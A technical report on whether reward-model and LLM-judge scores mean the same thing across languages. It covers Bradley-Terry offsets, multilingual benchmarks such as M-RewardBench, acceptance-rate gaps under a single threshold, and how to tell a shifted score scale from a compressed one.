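# Whether reward scores mean the same thing across languages

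## What a reward score is and what it leaves undefined

A reward score is a number that one AI model gives to another model's answer, with higher scores for better answers. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several drafts, train models to produce answers that score well, remove weak examples from training data, and block harmful text before it reaches a user.

Two kinds of model produce reward scores, and this report calls both "scorers". A reward model is a neural network trained on preferences, usually people's and sometimes another AI's. It takes a prompt (the user's question or request) and an answer, and outputs one number. An LLM judge is a general large language model, like those behind chatbots, given written instructions to grade an answer, for example from 1 to 5.

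Chatbots answer in many languages, so scorers have to grade many languages, and a 4 in Hindi may not mean the same as a 4 in English. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, compare reward scores to restaurant ratings. On Tabelog, a Japanese review site, 3.5 stars often marks a top restaurant, while 4.5 on Google Maps in the United States is ordinary. The two sites could agree about which of two restaurants is better and still give them very different stars. The way developers train reward models partly settles whether reward scores behave the same way, and experiments have to settle the rest.

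### How preferences become a number

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the usual way to build a reward model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking gives a preference for every pair of answers, so four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. The reward model started as a language model. OpenAI removed the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into word predictions, and trained the network to output a single number instead.

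One reason to collect comparisons rather than grades is that a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is better (Zhao, 2026, in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning).

To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that statisticians have long used to rank sports teams. Write r(x, a) for the score of answer a to prompt x. The formula is

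P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being the labeler's choice. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Training then adjusts the network's weights so that the choices the labelers really made come out as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, is

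loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)).

The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. In the second case, the next adjustment raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected one's.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions about people behind the formula. Every answer is assumed to have a fixed true value. Each annotator is assumed to perceive that value with a personal bias and to pick whichever of two answers looks better. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if the difference between an annotator's biases in perceiving the two answers has a standard logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) for every prompt and every answer.

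### The constant that the data cannot fix

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Suppose two answers to one prompt score 2 and 1. The lead is 1, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Adding 100 to both scores makes them 102 and 101 but leaves the lead, the probability and the loss unchanged.

The same holds for any amount f(x) that depends on the prompt alone:

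[r(x, a) + f(x)] − [r(x, b) + f(x)] = r(x, a) − r(x, b).

The amount added to the scores of all responses to a prompt can be 100 for one prompt and −7 for the next. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training models from preferences without a separate reward model, calls this a "well-known under-specification issue". It treats two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and notes that equivalent functions predict the same preferences. Zhao points out that, in practice, a reward model therefore has a separate, arbitrary zero point for each prompt.

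More data of the same kind does not help, because the pairs that train a reward model almost always contain two responses to the same prompt. Without comparisons between prompts, each prompt's scores have their own free constant. Chatbot leaderboards often use the same formula, but the whole table shares one free constant, because chains of comparisons connect every model with every other. The leaderboard that Sun and colleagues discuss has more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, over 26,000 per model on average.

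A translated prompt is one more league. A question in English and the same question in Hindi are the same question to a bilingual reader, but in the formula they are two different values of x, and f(x) may take a different value for each. Here are two imaginary reward models, scoring a better and a worse answer to one question in both languages:

| | English, better answer | English, worse answer | Hindi, better answer | Hindi, worse answer |
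|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Model B | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Model B adds a constant, or offset, of 3 to every Hindi score. Both models have the same loss on these pairs and perfect pairwise accuracy, meaning that they score the preferred answer above the rejected one in every pair, so the preference data doesn't favour A over B. But suppose a developer accepts only answers that score above 3. Using Model A, the developer would reject all four answers. Using Model B, the developer would accept both Hindi answers, including the one that labelers disliked, and reject the better English one.

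If a labeler compared an answer to a Hindi prompt with an answer to an English prompt, the comparison would provide the missing information about how scores in the two languages relate, because the prompt-dependent term f(x) no longer cancels when the prompts differ. Sun and colleagues argue for comparisons across prompts, but their aim is more effective learning rather than comparable score levels. Common practice is still to compare two answers to the same prompt.

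### Where the level comes from instead

A trained reward model outputs definite numbers, so something other than the preferences must set their level, and that is mostly the network's shared weights. Sun and colleagues note that a typical dataset compares each answer with only one other, giving N/2 comparisons for N answers. That is too few to estimate a separate score for each answer, and separate estimates would leave any new answer without a score. The network instead computes every score from features of the text, using the same weights for every prompt.

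Levels are a by-product of this. If careful hedging, for example, raises an answer's score under one prompt, it will probably do so under others, so a prompt whose answers all hedge carefully will have a higher level. This may be why levels are not just noise. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) subtracted each prompt's typical score from the scores given by six reward models, and all six then selected less helpful answers across prompts.

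How well the level carries over from one prompt to another depends on how smoothly the score varies with the prompt. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) argues that changing one word of a prompt without changing its meaning will probably not change which answers are helpful, so scores under the two versions should be comparable. But it also allows that the reward function may be "very rough" from prompt to prompt, in which case little of what the network learned about one prompt would apply to another.

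There is some evidence that reward scores can shift even when a prompt changes very little. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model. The model scored the same answer twice, with only a demographic attribute in the prompt changed. Scores were systematically higher with the white and male versions of the prompt. Answers that a language model had written for the white version scored 0.331 higher with that version than with the black version, and answers written for the black version also scored higher with the white version, by 0.153.

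Translation changes every word of the prompt, and normally every word of the answer too. The score gap between a good and a bad answer may therefore be different in Hindi, in addition to any shift in the overall level of scores. Preference data constrains these gaps only in the languages it covers. OpenAI's dataset for InstructGPT was over 96% English, so the gaps in other languages depended almost entirely on what the network carried over from English.

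The other influence on the level is regularisation, an extra term in the loss that keeps scores in a convenient range. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, needed one because they wanted to combine several reward models. Taking the median of five scores is meaningless if each model has chosen its own constant. They added a small multiple of

(r(x, a) + r(x, b))²

for every pair. For scores of 102 and 101 this comes to 41,209, for 2 and 1 it is 9, and for 0.5 and −0.5 it is zero. The lead is 1 in all three cases, so the preferences have no objection, and the extra term pulls the pair towards 0.5 and −0.5. That settles the constant, but by convention. The term centres a pair of superb answers on zero, and a pair of dreadful ones too.

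Other teams have seen the same drift. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports that scores fluctuated substantially during training until the developers added a term that held them around zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a similar term to keep the several output heads of one reward model from diverging. OpenAI used a simpler method for InstructGPT, shifting all scores by a single constant so that answers written by its labelers averaged zero. This makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change the offset between English and Hindi, because the scores for every prompt move by the same amount.

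Reward models trained on a grade for each answer, such as a helpfulness rating from 0 to 4, do not have this gap in their definition. Their loss measures how far the score is from the grade, so adding 100 to every score would sharply increase the loss. Eisenstein and colleagues note that models of this type are not underdetermined, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that the loss pulls the level of each prompt's scores towards the level of its ratings. The level then has the meaning the raters gave it, at least for the prompts and languages they rated.

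### LLM judges and worded grades

An LLM judge produces its score differently from a reward model. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, the reward models saw only a prompt and an answer, while the judges also received a written 1-to-5 rubric in the language they were grading. Such scales commonly label the numbers with words. For instance, *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) includes instructions for a model to write five answers to the same query, from poor (1) to excellent (5).

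A grade defined in words describes a single answer, without comparing it to another. The rubric's writer intends "excellent" to mean the same thing for any question in any language. A judge that gives higher grades to the same content in Hindi therefore misapplies its rubric, whereas a reward model can give higher scores in Hindi without contradicting its training pairs.

The judge's scale may still be unreliable. The word for "excellent" in a Hindi rubric may set an easier standard than the English word, and the judge may apply the same words unevenly. Zhou and colleagues found that average grades for the same content differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Examples can make the words more definite. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* reports that judges agreed better with the true scores when given graded examples, and best with eight.

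Judges' scores are also coarse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten separate grades per answer from each of two judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and between a quarter and just over a third of the pairs within a prompt still tied. A reward model rarely produces ties because its scores are continuous. A judge's scores can therefore rank answers less informatively than a reward model's, even when their level is better defined.

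### Three strengths of comparison

Some comparisons require more of reward scores than others. The least demanding is ranking answers to the same prompt. Stretching or shifting the scale doesn't change this ranking as long as higher scores stay higher, even if the scale changes differently for each prompt. Pairwise accuracy measures only this ranking, so it is all that the usual benchmarks for reward models test.

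Comparing the sizes of differences, such as whether answer a beats b by as much as c beats d, requires more than ranking answers. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change these differences, but stretching the scores does. In a Bradley–Terry model, the size of a difference has a definite meaning: each additional point of lead multiplies the odds of being preferred by about 2.7. This assumes that annotators' biases vary by the same amount for every prompt. If annotators disagree more in one language, the same difference in quality produces a smaller lead there.

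The size of a score difference matters because training responds to it. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) consider two good answers, one that beats a reference answer 99% of the time and another that beats it 99.9% of the time. Few readers would notice much difference between them, but their scores are 2.3 apart. At an ordinary setting, training on the raw scores multiplies the better answer's probability, relative to the other's, by ten. Wang and colleagues propose subtracting the reference answer's score and then flattening the scale above it, which reduces that factor from ten to 1.01. The subtraction also cancels f(x), so a score of zero has a meaning for each prompt, such as "as harmless as a polite refusal".

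The most demanding comparison is between score levels across prompts, to judge whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to a different prompt, or whether an answer is good enough in itself. A constant added to the score of every answer to a prompt can make this comparison wrong if it differs between prompts. Comparing a Hindi score with an English one is always a comparison of this kind.

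| Use | What happens | What the scores must get right | Does a constant per prompt matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | A model writes n answers to a prompt and the user gets the top-scoring one | Order within the prompt | No |
| Preference pairs | Developers pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one as training data | Order; also size, if they keep only pairs with a wide gap | No |
| Reinforcement learning | A model learns to write answers that score higher | Size of differences | In theory no |
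| Averaging over languages, to compare two models on the same prompts | Developers average each model's scores and subtract | Size of differences, equal in every language | No |
| Averaging by language, to compare languages | Developers set one model's Hindi average beside its English average | Level across prompts | Yes |
| Data filtering | Developers keep the answers above a cut-off, or the top share of a mixed pool | Level across prompts | Yes |
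| Safety gates | A system blocks each answer that falls on the wrong side of a cut-off | Level across prompts, tied to actual harm | Yes |

*Direct Preference Optimization* shows that, in theory, reinforcement learning has the same best possible model under any two rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt.

Averages over languages need two rows because they are used both to compare models and to compare languages. When two models answer the same prompts, each prompt's constant cancels in the difference between their averages. The weighting can still be a problem, since a language with more widely spread scores counts for more in the total. Comparing a single model's English and Hindi scores does not cancel the constants, so the result includes the offset between the two languages.

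When developers filter answers by reward score, a cut-off chosen on one set of data may keep a very different share of the answers in another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set cut-offs that kept 30% of the answers in one part of a dataset. For five of six reward models, the same cut-offs kept between 46% and 60% of the answers in a related dataset. A developer who applies one cut-off to all languages (a global threshold) takes the same risk with every language added.

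A safety gate is harder still, because it compares each answer's score with a cut-off rather than with the scores of other answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley–Terry score "has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning", and that safety gating needs a further calibration step to convert scores into probabilities. That step needs an anchor outside the scorer to fix what a score means, such as human labels of which answers are harmful. If all the labels are for English answers, they fix the meaning of English scores only.

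## Testing whether a scorer treats languages alike

Preference data doesn't determine the offset between scores in different languages, and an LLM judge may apply its rubric unevenly across languages, so the only way to know how a particular scorer behaves is to measure it. The basic test is to give the scorer the same content in several languages and check whether the scores change.

### The procedure

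1. Collect parallel items: the same prompts and answers in every language, equal in content and quality. Include mediocre answers, because excellent ones bunch at the top of the scale in every language and leave little room for a difference to appear.
2. Score every item in every language with the same settings. For an LLM judge, keep the instructions and rubric in one language throughout, so that only the graded text changes.
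3. Average the scores in each language and subtract the English average.
4. Test whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.
5. Choose one cut-off using a separate batch of items, apply it to every language, and record the share of answers that pass. The highest share minus the lowest is the acceptance-rate gap.

The hardest condition to meet is that the texts be equally good in every language. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, collected over a million scores from four LLM judges in 27 languages. On their translation task, language accounted for 32.5% of the variation in scores. But one of the three translation datasets contained machine output, which is worse in some languages than in others. Without that dataset, the figure fell to 3%.

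Faulty test materials can also produce a false effect. Datta and Baitalik, in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tested whether judges mark down hedged answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English). A small pilot suggested a large penalty, but most of it disappeared after they repaired their multilingual templates.

Statistical significance isn't enough in step 4, because with thousands of scores even a trivial shift will be significant. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, used stronger controls in a related test, which compares language models' stereotype scores in English and other languages. Kumar reworded the English items to measure how much scores shift within one language, checked the shifts item by item, and injected artificial shifts to confirm that the test would detect them. Average scores were lower than in English in all 70 combinations of model and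 language. In Hindi, Korean and Swahili, three of the seven languages, the drop clearly exceeded the effect of rewording. The same controls would work for reward scores and take little extra work.

### The usual test covers only ranking

Parallel items for scorers already exist, but researchers have mainly used them to measure pairwise accuracy. The standard collection is M-RewardBench (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), a translation of RewardBench, an English benchmark in which each item has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. M-RewardBench has about 2,870 items in each of 22 languages besides English, divided into four categories: Chat, Chat-Hard (pairs designed to mislead the scorer), Safety and Reasoning.

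Gureja and colleagues tested more than 20 scorers, and all of them ranked answers less accurately in other languages than in English. Accuracy fell by 3% on average for LLM judges and by more than 8% for reward models. The accuracy of the best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, varied only from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French. The reward model URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B ranged from 64.0% in Hebrew to 79.8% in Spanish, and BTRM-Qwen-2-7B from 60.5% in Greek to 75.5% in Portuguese. Accuracy tended to be higher in languages with more data.

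*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a similar order when judges compared answers to exam questions in 15 languages, with European languages first, then Asian and then African ones. Italian came out ahead of Chinese and Japanese, which have more training text, so closeness to English may matter as well as the amount of data. *CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer scorers, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rank answers better than the scorers that Gureja and colleagues tested.

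A scorer can be equally accurate in two languages and still make different choices in them, since it may get different pairs right. Gureja and colleagues therefore also measured how often each scorer chose the same answer in English and in translation. No scorer did so every time, and the more accurate scorers were not always more consistent. Gemma 2 9B, for example, was more accurate on average than Llama 3 70B but less consistent.

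How the translations were made matters for any test that assumes equal quality across languages. Gureja and colleagues produced the M-RewardBench translations with the Google Translate API. People then checked the output and removed items with several translation errors, along with items that depend on English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". Zhou and colleagues, who used M-RewardBench in their experiment, wrongly describe it as the work of professional human translators.

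Translation quality affected the results. Accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower when Gureja and colleagues repeated the test with translations from NLLB 3.3B, a weaker translation model. They also asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose the better answer in a sample of pairs. After the team had filtered the items and corrected some labels, the speakers' choices matched the original English labels in 94% to 98% of cases. This is good evidence that the better answer in each pair was still the better one after translation into those three languages. It doesn't establish that a Hindi answer reads as well as its English original, which a comparison of score levels requires.

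### The main experiment on score levels

In a July 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues scored the same material for a different purpose. They combined RewardBench with M-RewardBench to cover 23 languages, including English, and tested four reward models (URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, BTRM-Qwen-2-7B and two from the Skywork-Reward series) and four LLM judges (Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, LLaMA 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B). Of the eight, only M-Prometheus was trained specifically for multilingual evaluation.

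Each reward model scored 100 answers per category in each language, 9,200 in all. Zhou and colleagues used only the rejected answer from each pair, because the scores of rejected answers vary more and rarely reach the top of the scale. To compare reward models with each other, they put the models' scores on a common scale centred on zero. These are the averages for ten of the languages:

| Language | Judges' average (1 to 5) | Reward models' average (common scale) |
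|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Korean | 3.46 | 0.07 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Arabic | 3.39 | 0.22 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The judges' average scores for the same content differ by up to half a point across languages. English has the lowest average of the 23 languages when the reward models do the scoring, and one of the lowest when the judges do.

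Zhou and colleagues tested significance with a one-way analysis of variance, which compares the variation between language averages with the variation among answers within a language. If language made no difference, the F-value would be about 1 or lower. It was between 2.3 and 5.4 for the judges and between 4.1 and 29.1 for the reward models, and was significant at the 0.001 level for all eight scorers. The test is conservative because it counts differences between easy and hard items as noise. The items are the same in every language, so an item-by-item comparison would remove that noise.

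Languages with less text on the web also tended to get higher scores. Zhou and colleagues compared each language's average score with its share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For the reward models the association was strong, with a Spearman correlation of −0.81 (1 means two rankings are identical, and −1 means they are exactly reversed). The judges showed a weaker association in the same direction. The higher scores may be surprising, since models usually perform worse in lower-resource languages. Zhou and colleagues link them partly to the models' uncertainty.

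The "lower-resource" languages in this experiment are lower-resource only relative to the others tested. A test of judges that grade answers about images, also titled *Lost in Translation* (2026), reused the languages of M-RewardBench and added Kazakh because none of the originals counted as low-resource. The correlation therefore describes languages from Hebrew and Hindi up to English, and whether it holds for Yoruba or Wolof is unknown.

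The eight scorers agree more about which languages score highest and lowest than about the order of the rest. *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators*, the workshop version of the study by Zhou, Resck and colleagues, reports how closely each scorer's language averages correlate with those of the others. The mean correlation was 0.53 on Chat-Hard, but over all categories several pairs of scorers were close to zero. M-Prometheus departs from the general pattern, as its average over the four categories is fourth highest for English among the 23 languages, well above Arabic and Hebrew. In the Safety category, the judges' average was also higher for English (2.59) than for Hebrew, Arabic or Ukrainian. A developer therefore can't assume that the offsets measured for one scorer apply to another, or to every kind of prompt.

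For the last step, Zhou and colleagues set a cut-off for each model and category at the median score of held-out items and applied it to all languages. These were the acceptance-rate gaps for the reward models:

| Category | Acceptance-rate gap |
|---|---|
| Chat-Hard | 43.0 points |
| Safety | 36.9 points |
| Chat | 33.8 points |
| Reasoning | 20.1 points |
| Average | 33.4 points |

The study gives 43 points as the maximum difference, but the figures in this table seem to be averages over the four reward models, and the difference can be larger for a single model. With one of the Skywork models, 23% of English answers in the Safety category passed, compared with 67% of Ukrainian ones, a difference of 44 points.

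### Why pairwise accuracy misses an offset

A modest offset can produce gaps of this size. Suppose answers in English and another language are equally good. A reward model's English scores follow a bell curve with a median of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5, and its scores in the other language follow the same curve, moved up by 3. If the developer sets the cut-off at the English median, 50% of English answers pass. In the other language, the cut-off is 3 points, or 0.6 standard deviations, below the median, so 73% of answers pass, an acceptance-rate gap of 23 percentage points.

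Pairwise accuracy would be identical in the two languages, because the offset raises the scores of both answers in a pair and cancels in every comparison. A larger or harder benchmark would not reveal the offset.

The size of the gap also depends on where the cut-off is:

| Cut-off | English answers that pass | Other-language answers that pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 16% | 34% | 2.2 |
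| 10 | 2.3% | 8.1% | 3.5 |

At a strict cut-off, the gap is small in percentage points, but answers in the other language are more than three times as likely to pass. Zhou and colleagues report gaps only at the median. A developer who plans to accept the top 2% of answers should run the test at that cut-off. The example also assumes that scores are equally spread in both languages, which may not hold for real scorers.

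Zhou and colleagues stress that their scorers looked reliable by the usual standard, with pairwise accuracy "above 90%", but their detailed results show only one of the eight above that level. Averaged over 23 languages and two categories, Chat and Safety, the four reward models reached 90.9%, 88.5%, 84.8% and 83.0%, and the judges between 80.0% and 87.5%. Accuracy also sometimes varied by language. URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B ranked 97% of English Chat pairs correctly but only 56% of Hebrew ones, close to the 50% expected by chance, so an ordinary ranking test would have exposed a problem with Hebrew. These accuracy figures exclude Chat-Hard, the category with the 43-point gap.

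A narrower version of the argument still holds. Many of the scorers in the experiment did not have high pairwise accuracy, but among the combinations of reward model, language and category where it exceeded 95%, acceptance rates still differed by up to 34 points. High accuracy is therefore compatible with large gaps in acceptance rates.

### Other explanations for the shifts

Machine translation may have made some answers better or worse than their originals, and Zhou and colleagues had no separate measure of quality in each language. Bad translation would normally lower scores, but the reward models scored every translated language above the untranslated English. Reward models might conceivably give higher scores to the smooth, literal style of machine translation. That could help to explain why English came last, but not the gap in scores between Greek and Indonesian, since Google Translate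 produced both.

A more serious objection is that Zhou and colleagues gave the judges instructions and a rubric in the language of the answer, so the language of the instructions and the language of the answer changed together. Mehrabi and colleagues measured the effect of the instructions' language by translating the instructions and leaving the graded text unchanged. The average score rose by 0.83 for Gemma 3 27B, but fell by 0.20 and 0.10 for two Qwen models and by 0.32 for Aya Expanse 32B, one of the judges in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. In Yoruba, Aya's average fell by 2.16 points on a five-point scale.

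Some of this may come from poor translations of the instructions, since native speakers checked only some of them. Gemma's scores with the plain English instructions were also unusually low. Even so, effects of this size could account for a half-point difference between Hindi and Italian. The judges' results show that the whole set-up, including the rubric, gives different scores in different languages. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the graded text.

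This objection doesn't apply to the reward models, which received no rubric and provide the stronger evidence. But it is a reason to keep the rubric in English, which removes one source of variation. Doing so loses little accuracy, since Liu, Fan and Fu (2026), in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, found no clear gain for one judge when they translated its instructions.

If a test uses only rejected answers, a higher average score in Hindi is also ambiguous. The scorer could be raising all Hindi scores, or it could be separating good answers from bad less clearly and scoring the bad ones too near the middle. Only the first is an offset, and distinguishing the two requires scores for good answers too.

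*Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (Chung and Freienthal, 2026) generates synthetic dialogues under the same conditions in three Finno-Ugric languages, rather than translating them. Judges' ratings of grammar and fluency were stable across the languages, but their ratings of coherence were not. This design avoids translation artifacts, but it assumes that the dialogues are equally good in each language, and a language model may write better in one of them even under identical conditions.

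### Changing only the language of the answer

A standard parallel test translates both the prompt and the answer. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) translated only the answer. Their benchmark, CARB, covers ten cultures and their languages. To test consistency, they took 100 questions per language about everyday cultural knowledge, translated each answer into ten languages, and had reward models score every version with the original prompt.

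They then compared each score with the score of the answer in the prompt's own language. If Δ is the difference between the two, then

consistency = e^(−k·|Δ|),

where k sets how quickly consistency falls as the difference grows. With k = 1, identical scores give 1, a difference of 0.5 gives 0.61 and a difference of 3 gives 0.05. The formula ignores the direction of the difference, so a model that favours English and one that penalises it can have the same consistency. It also uses the raw difference, so a reward model with widely spread scores will look less consistent than one with a narrow range unless k allows for that.

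Consistency varied widely across reward models and prompt languages. Models that did better on the rest of CARB were generally more consistent. The best of them scored answers to Chinese prompts fairly evenly across languages, while the next two tended to score English answers higher.

Unlike Zhou and colleagues' test, CARB's measures a reward model's preference for one answer language over another. The prompt stays the same, so any arbitrary constant that the model adds for each prompt cancels. The preference matters to a developer who picks the best of several drafts that might be in different languages. But some preference is reasonable, because someone who asks a question in Thai has good cause to complain about an answer in Korean. Perfect consistency is therefore not obviously the right target. The test also doesn't measure the offset between a Hindi conversation and an English one,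 where the constants don't cancel.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a way to judge the size of a shift. For 300 items in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, they compared the effect of changing an answer's language with the effect of changing its cultural content, which should affect the score. The strongest models' scores moved more when the content changed, while weaker models' scores moved more in response to surface features such as language, phrasing and explicit cultural labels.

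LLM judges can compare two languages directly. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) showed four judges pairs of answers that were translations of each other, one in English and one in Chinese. The judges mostly called ties, and when they chose, they more often picked the Chinese version. Yin also translated 419 ordinary pairs into Chinese and into a mixture of the two languages. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of the judges' preferences then flipped, and every judge was most accurate in English. A judge can therefore rank less reliably in Chinese without generally preferring English.

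### Newer and stronger judges

Zhou and colleagues repeated their experiment on two of the four categories with two more judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, using the same rubric.

| Judge and category | Highest minus lowest language average (1 to 5) | Spearman correlation with share of web text | Acceptance-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, Safety | 0.63 | −0.58 | 19.6 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Chat-Hard | 0.55 | −0.71 | 14.0 points |
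| Qwen3-32B, Safety | 1.28 | −0.68 | 32.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B, Chat-Hard | 0.71 | −0.73 | 29.7 points |

Hindi and Hebrew again got some of the highest scores and English some of the lowest when the judges were GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. Neither was a frontier model when the study appeared, although Zhou and colleagues call them "frontier judges". GPT-4.1-mini is the smaller version of an OpenAI model, and Qwen3-32B is a mid-sized open model. Both came out in April 2025, more than a year before the study, and much stronger judges were available by then.

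In November 2026, Liu and colleagues published a test of three more recent judges: GPT-6.1, the open model Qwen3.8-27B, and Jev, a cheap model from the company TypeSafe AI that outputs a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. The test used 311 exam questions in 23 languages, including low-resource ones such as Yoruba. Each question appeared once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one, and the judge had to classify the answer as correct or incorrect. The instructions were all in English, so this test avoids the problem of the translated rubric.

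GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as in English 97.8% of the time, Jev 93.4% and Qwen 85.7%. Jev's agreement varied widely between languages, with 96.8% in Albanian and 77.5% in Yoruba.

Liu and colleagues also checked which way the verdicts changed. In low-resource languages, 8.25% of all answers were wrong ones that Jev had rejected in English but now accepted. Half of the answers were wrong by design, so Jev newly accepted about one wrong answer in six, compared with about one in fifty for GPT-6.1. Jev uses the same threshold in every language, accepting an answer if its probability of being correct exceeds 0.5. This threshold was more lenient in low-resource languages, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Qwen mostly made the opposite error, rejecting correct answers that it had accepted in English. Scorers are therefore often, but not always, more lenient in lower-resource languages.

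GPT-6.1's consistency across languages on exam questions is encouraging, but exam questions are a favourable case. Each has one correct option, so a judge that knows the answer can give the same verdict in any language. Helpfulness grades from 1 to 5 have no answer key, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-6.1 would grade helpfulness consistently across languages.

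## Telling a shifted scale from a compressed one

Studies disagree about what happens to scores in lower-resource languages. Zhou and colleagues found that scores go up. *MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) found that bad answers score too high in these languages and good answers too low. It contrasts this with an earlier 2024 result by Hada and colleagues that LLM judges often give higher scores in low-resource languages. *CroCo* found hardly any difference between languages.

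Some of these findings may be compatible. A scorer may compress a language's scores into a narrower range instead of shifting them all by the same amount. Testing only bad answers can't distinguish compression from a shift.

### Offset and compression in one formula

Suppose that a scorer's numbers follow a straight line:

score = a + b × quality.

If the score is a + b × quality, where quality is how good an answer is on a scale that doesn't depend on language, then a is the offset and b is how many points the score rises for each point of quality. In this example, English has a = 0 and b = 1, and another language has a = 1 and b = 0.6.

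| Quality of the answer | English score | Score in the other language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5 | −2 | +3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | −1 |

A tester who has only answers of quality −5 will find that answers in the other language score 3 points higher, while one who has only answers of quality 5 will find that they score 1 point lower. Both measurements are correct, but neither tester can work out a and b, because one level of quality gives one equation with two unknowns.

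Mistaking a compressed scale for a shifted one matters when someone tries to correct the scores. Subtracting 3 points from every score in the other language would bring the bad answers into line with English. But it would also lower the good answer from 4 to 1, compared with 5 in English.

With compression, the language that a global threshold favours also depends on where the threshold is set, whereas an offset favours the same language at any threshold. In the example, a threshold of −3 accepts the bad answer only in the other language, while a threshold of 4.5 accepts the good answer only in English.

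Pairwise accuracy can't detect an offset, but compression may lower it. The good answer leads the bad one by 10 points in English and by 6 in the other language, so without random error the scorer would rank the pair correctly in both. Real scores contain random error, which overturns a smaller lead more often. If the error in the lead has a standard deviation of 5 points, the scorer ranks the pair correctly 98% of the time in English and 88% in the other language. More random error in one language would also lower accuracy there, so a drop in accuracy is only a hint of compression.

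Telling a shifted scale from a compressed one requires items at two levels of quality or more, and at least three to check that the score rises linearly with quality. These levels must be set independently of the scorer. Otherwise, if quality varies less in one language, perhaps because translation has made the best answers worse, the scores in that language will be closer together and the scale will look compressed even though the scorer applies the same scale to both languages.

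### Good and bad answers in 122 languages

Son and colleagues tested two levels of quality using Belebele, a reading test that human translators put into 122 languages. Each prompt asks for an example of a reading-comprehension exercise in a given language. The good answer is a real Belebele exercise, with a passage, a question and a set of choices. The bad answer combines these parts from different exercises, so it makes no sense. Each language has 50 items, and the bad answers mix the same parts in every language.

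The average scores for good and bad answers moved towards each other as the amount of text available in a language fell. This happened with two judges, GPT-4 and the open model Prometheus 2 8x7B, and with one reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2.

To measure this, Son and colleagues defined a Language Consistency Index. For each language, they subtracted the average score of the bad answers from the average score of the good ones. They divided each gap by the largest gap in any language, then averaged the results. For two languages with gaps of 10 and 6, the index is (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8. OpenAI's models scored about 0.8 or higher, while open judges and reward models rarely exceeded 0.6.

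The index measures compression and ignores offsets, since adding 3 points to every score in a language leaves its gap unchanged. A scorer could have a perfect index and still give Hindi responses far higher scores than equally good English ones. One language with an unusually large gap would also lower the index, because every other language's gap is measured against it.

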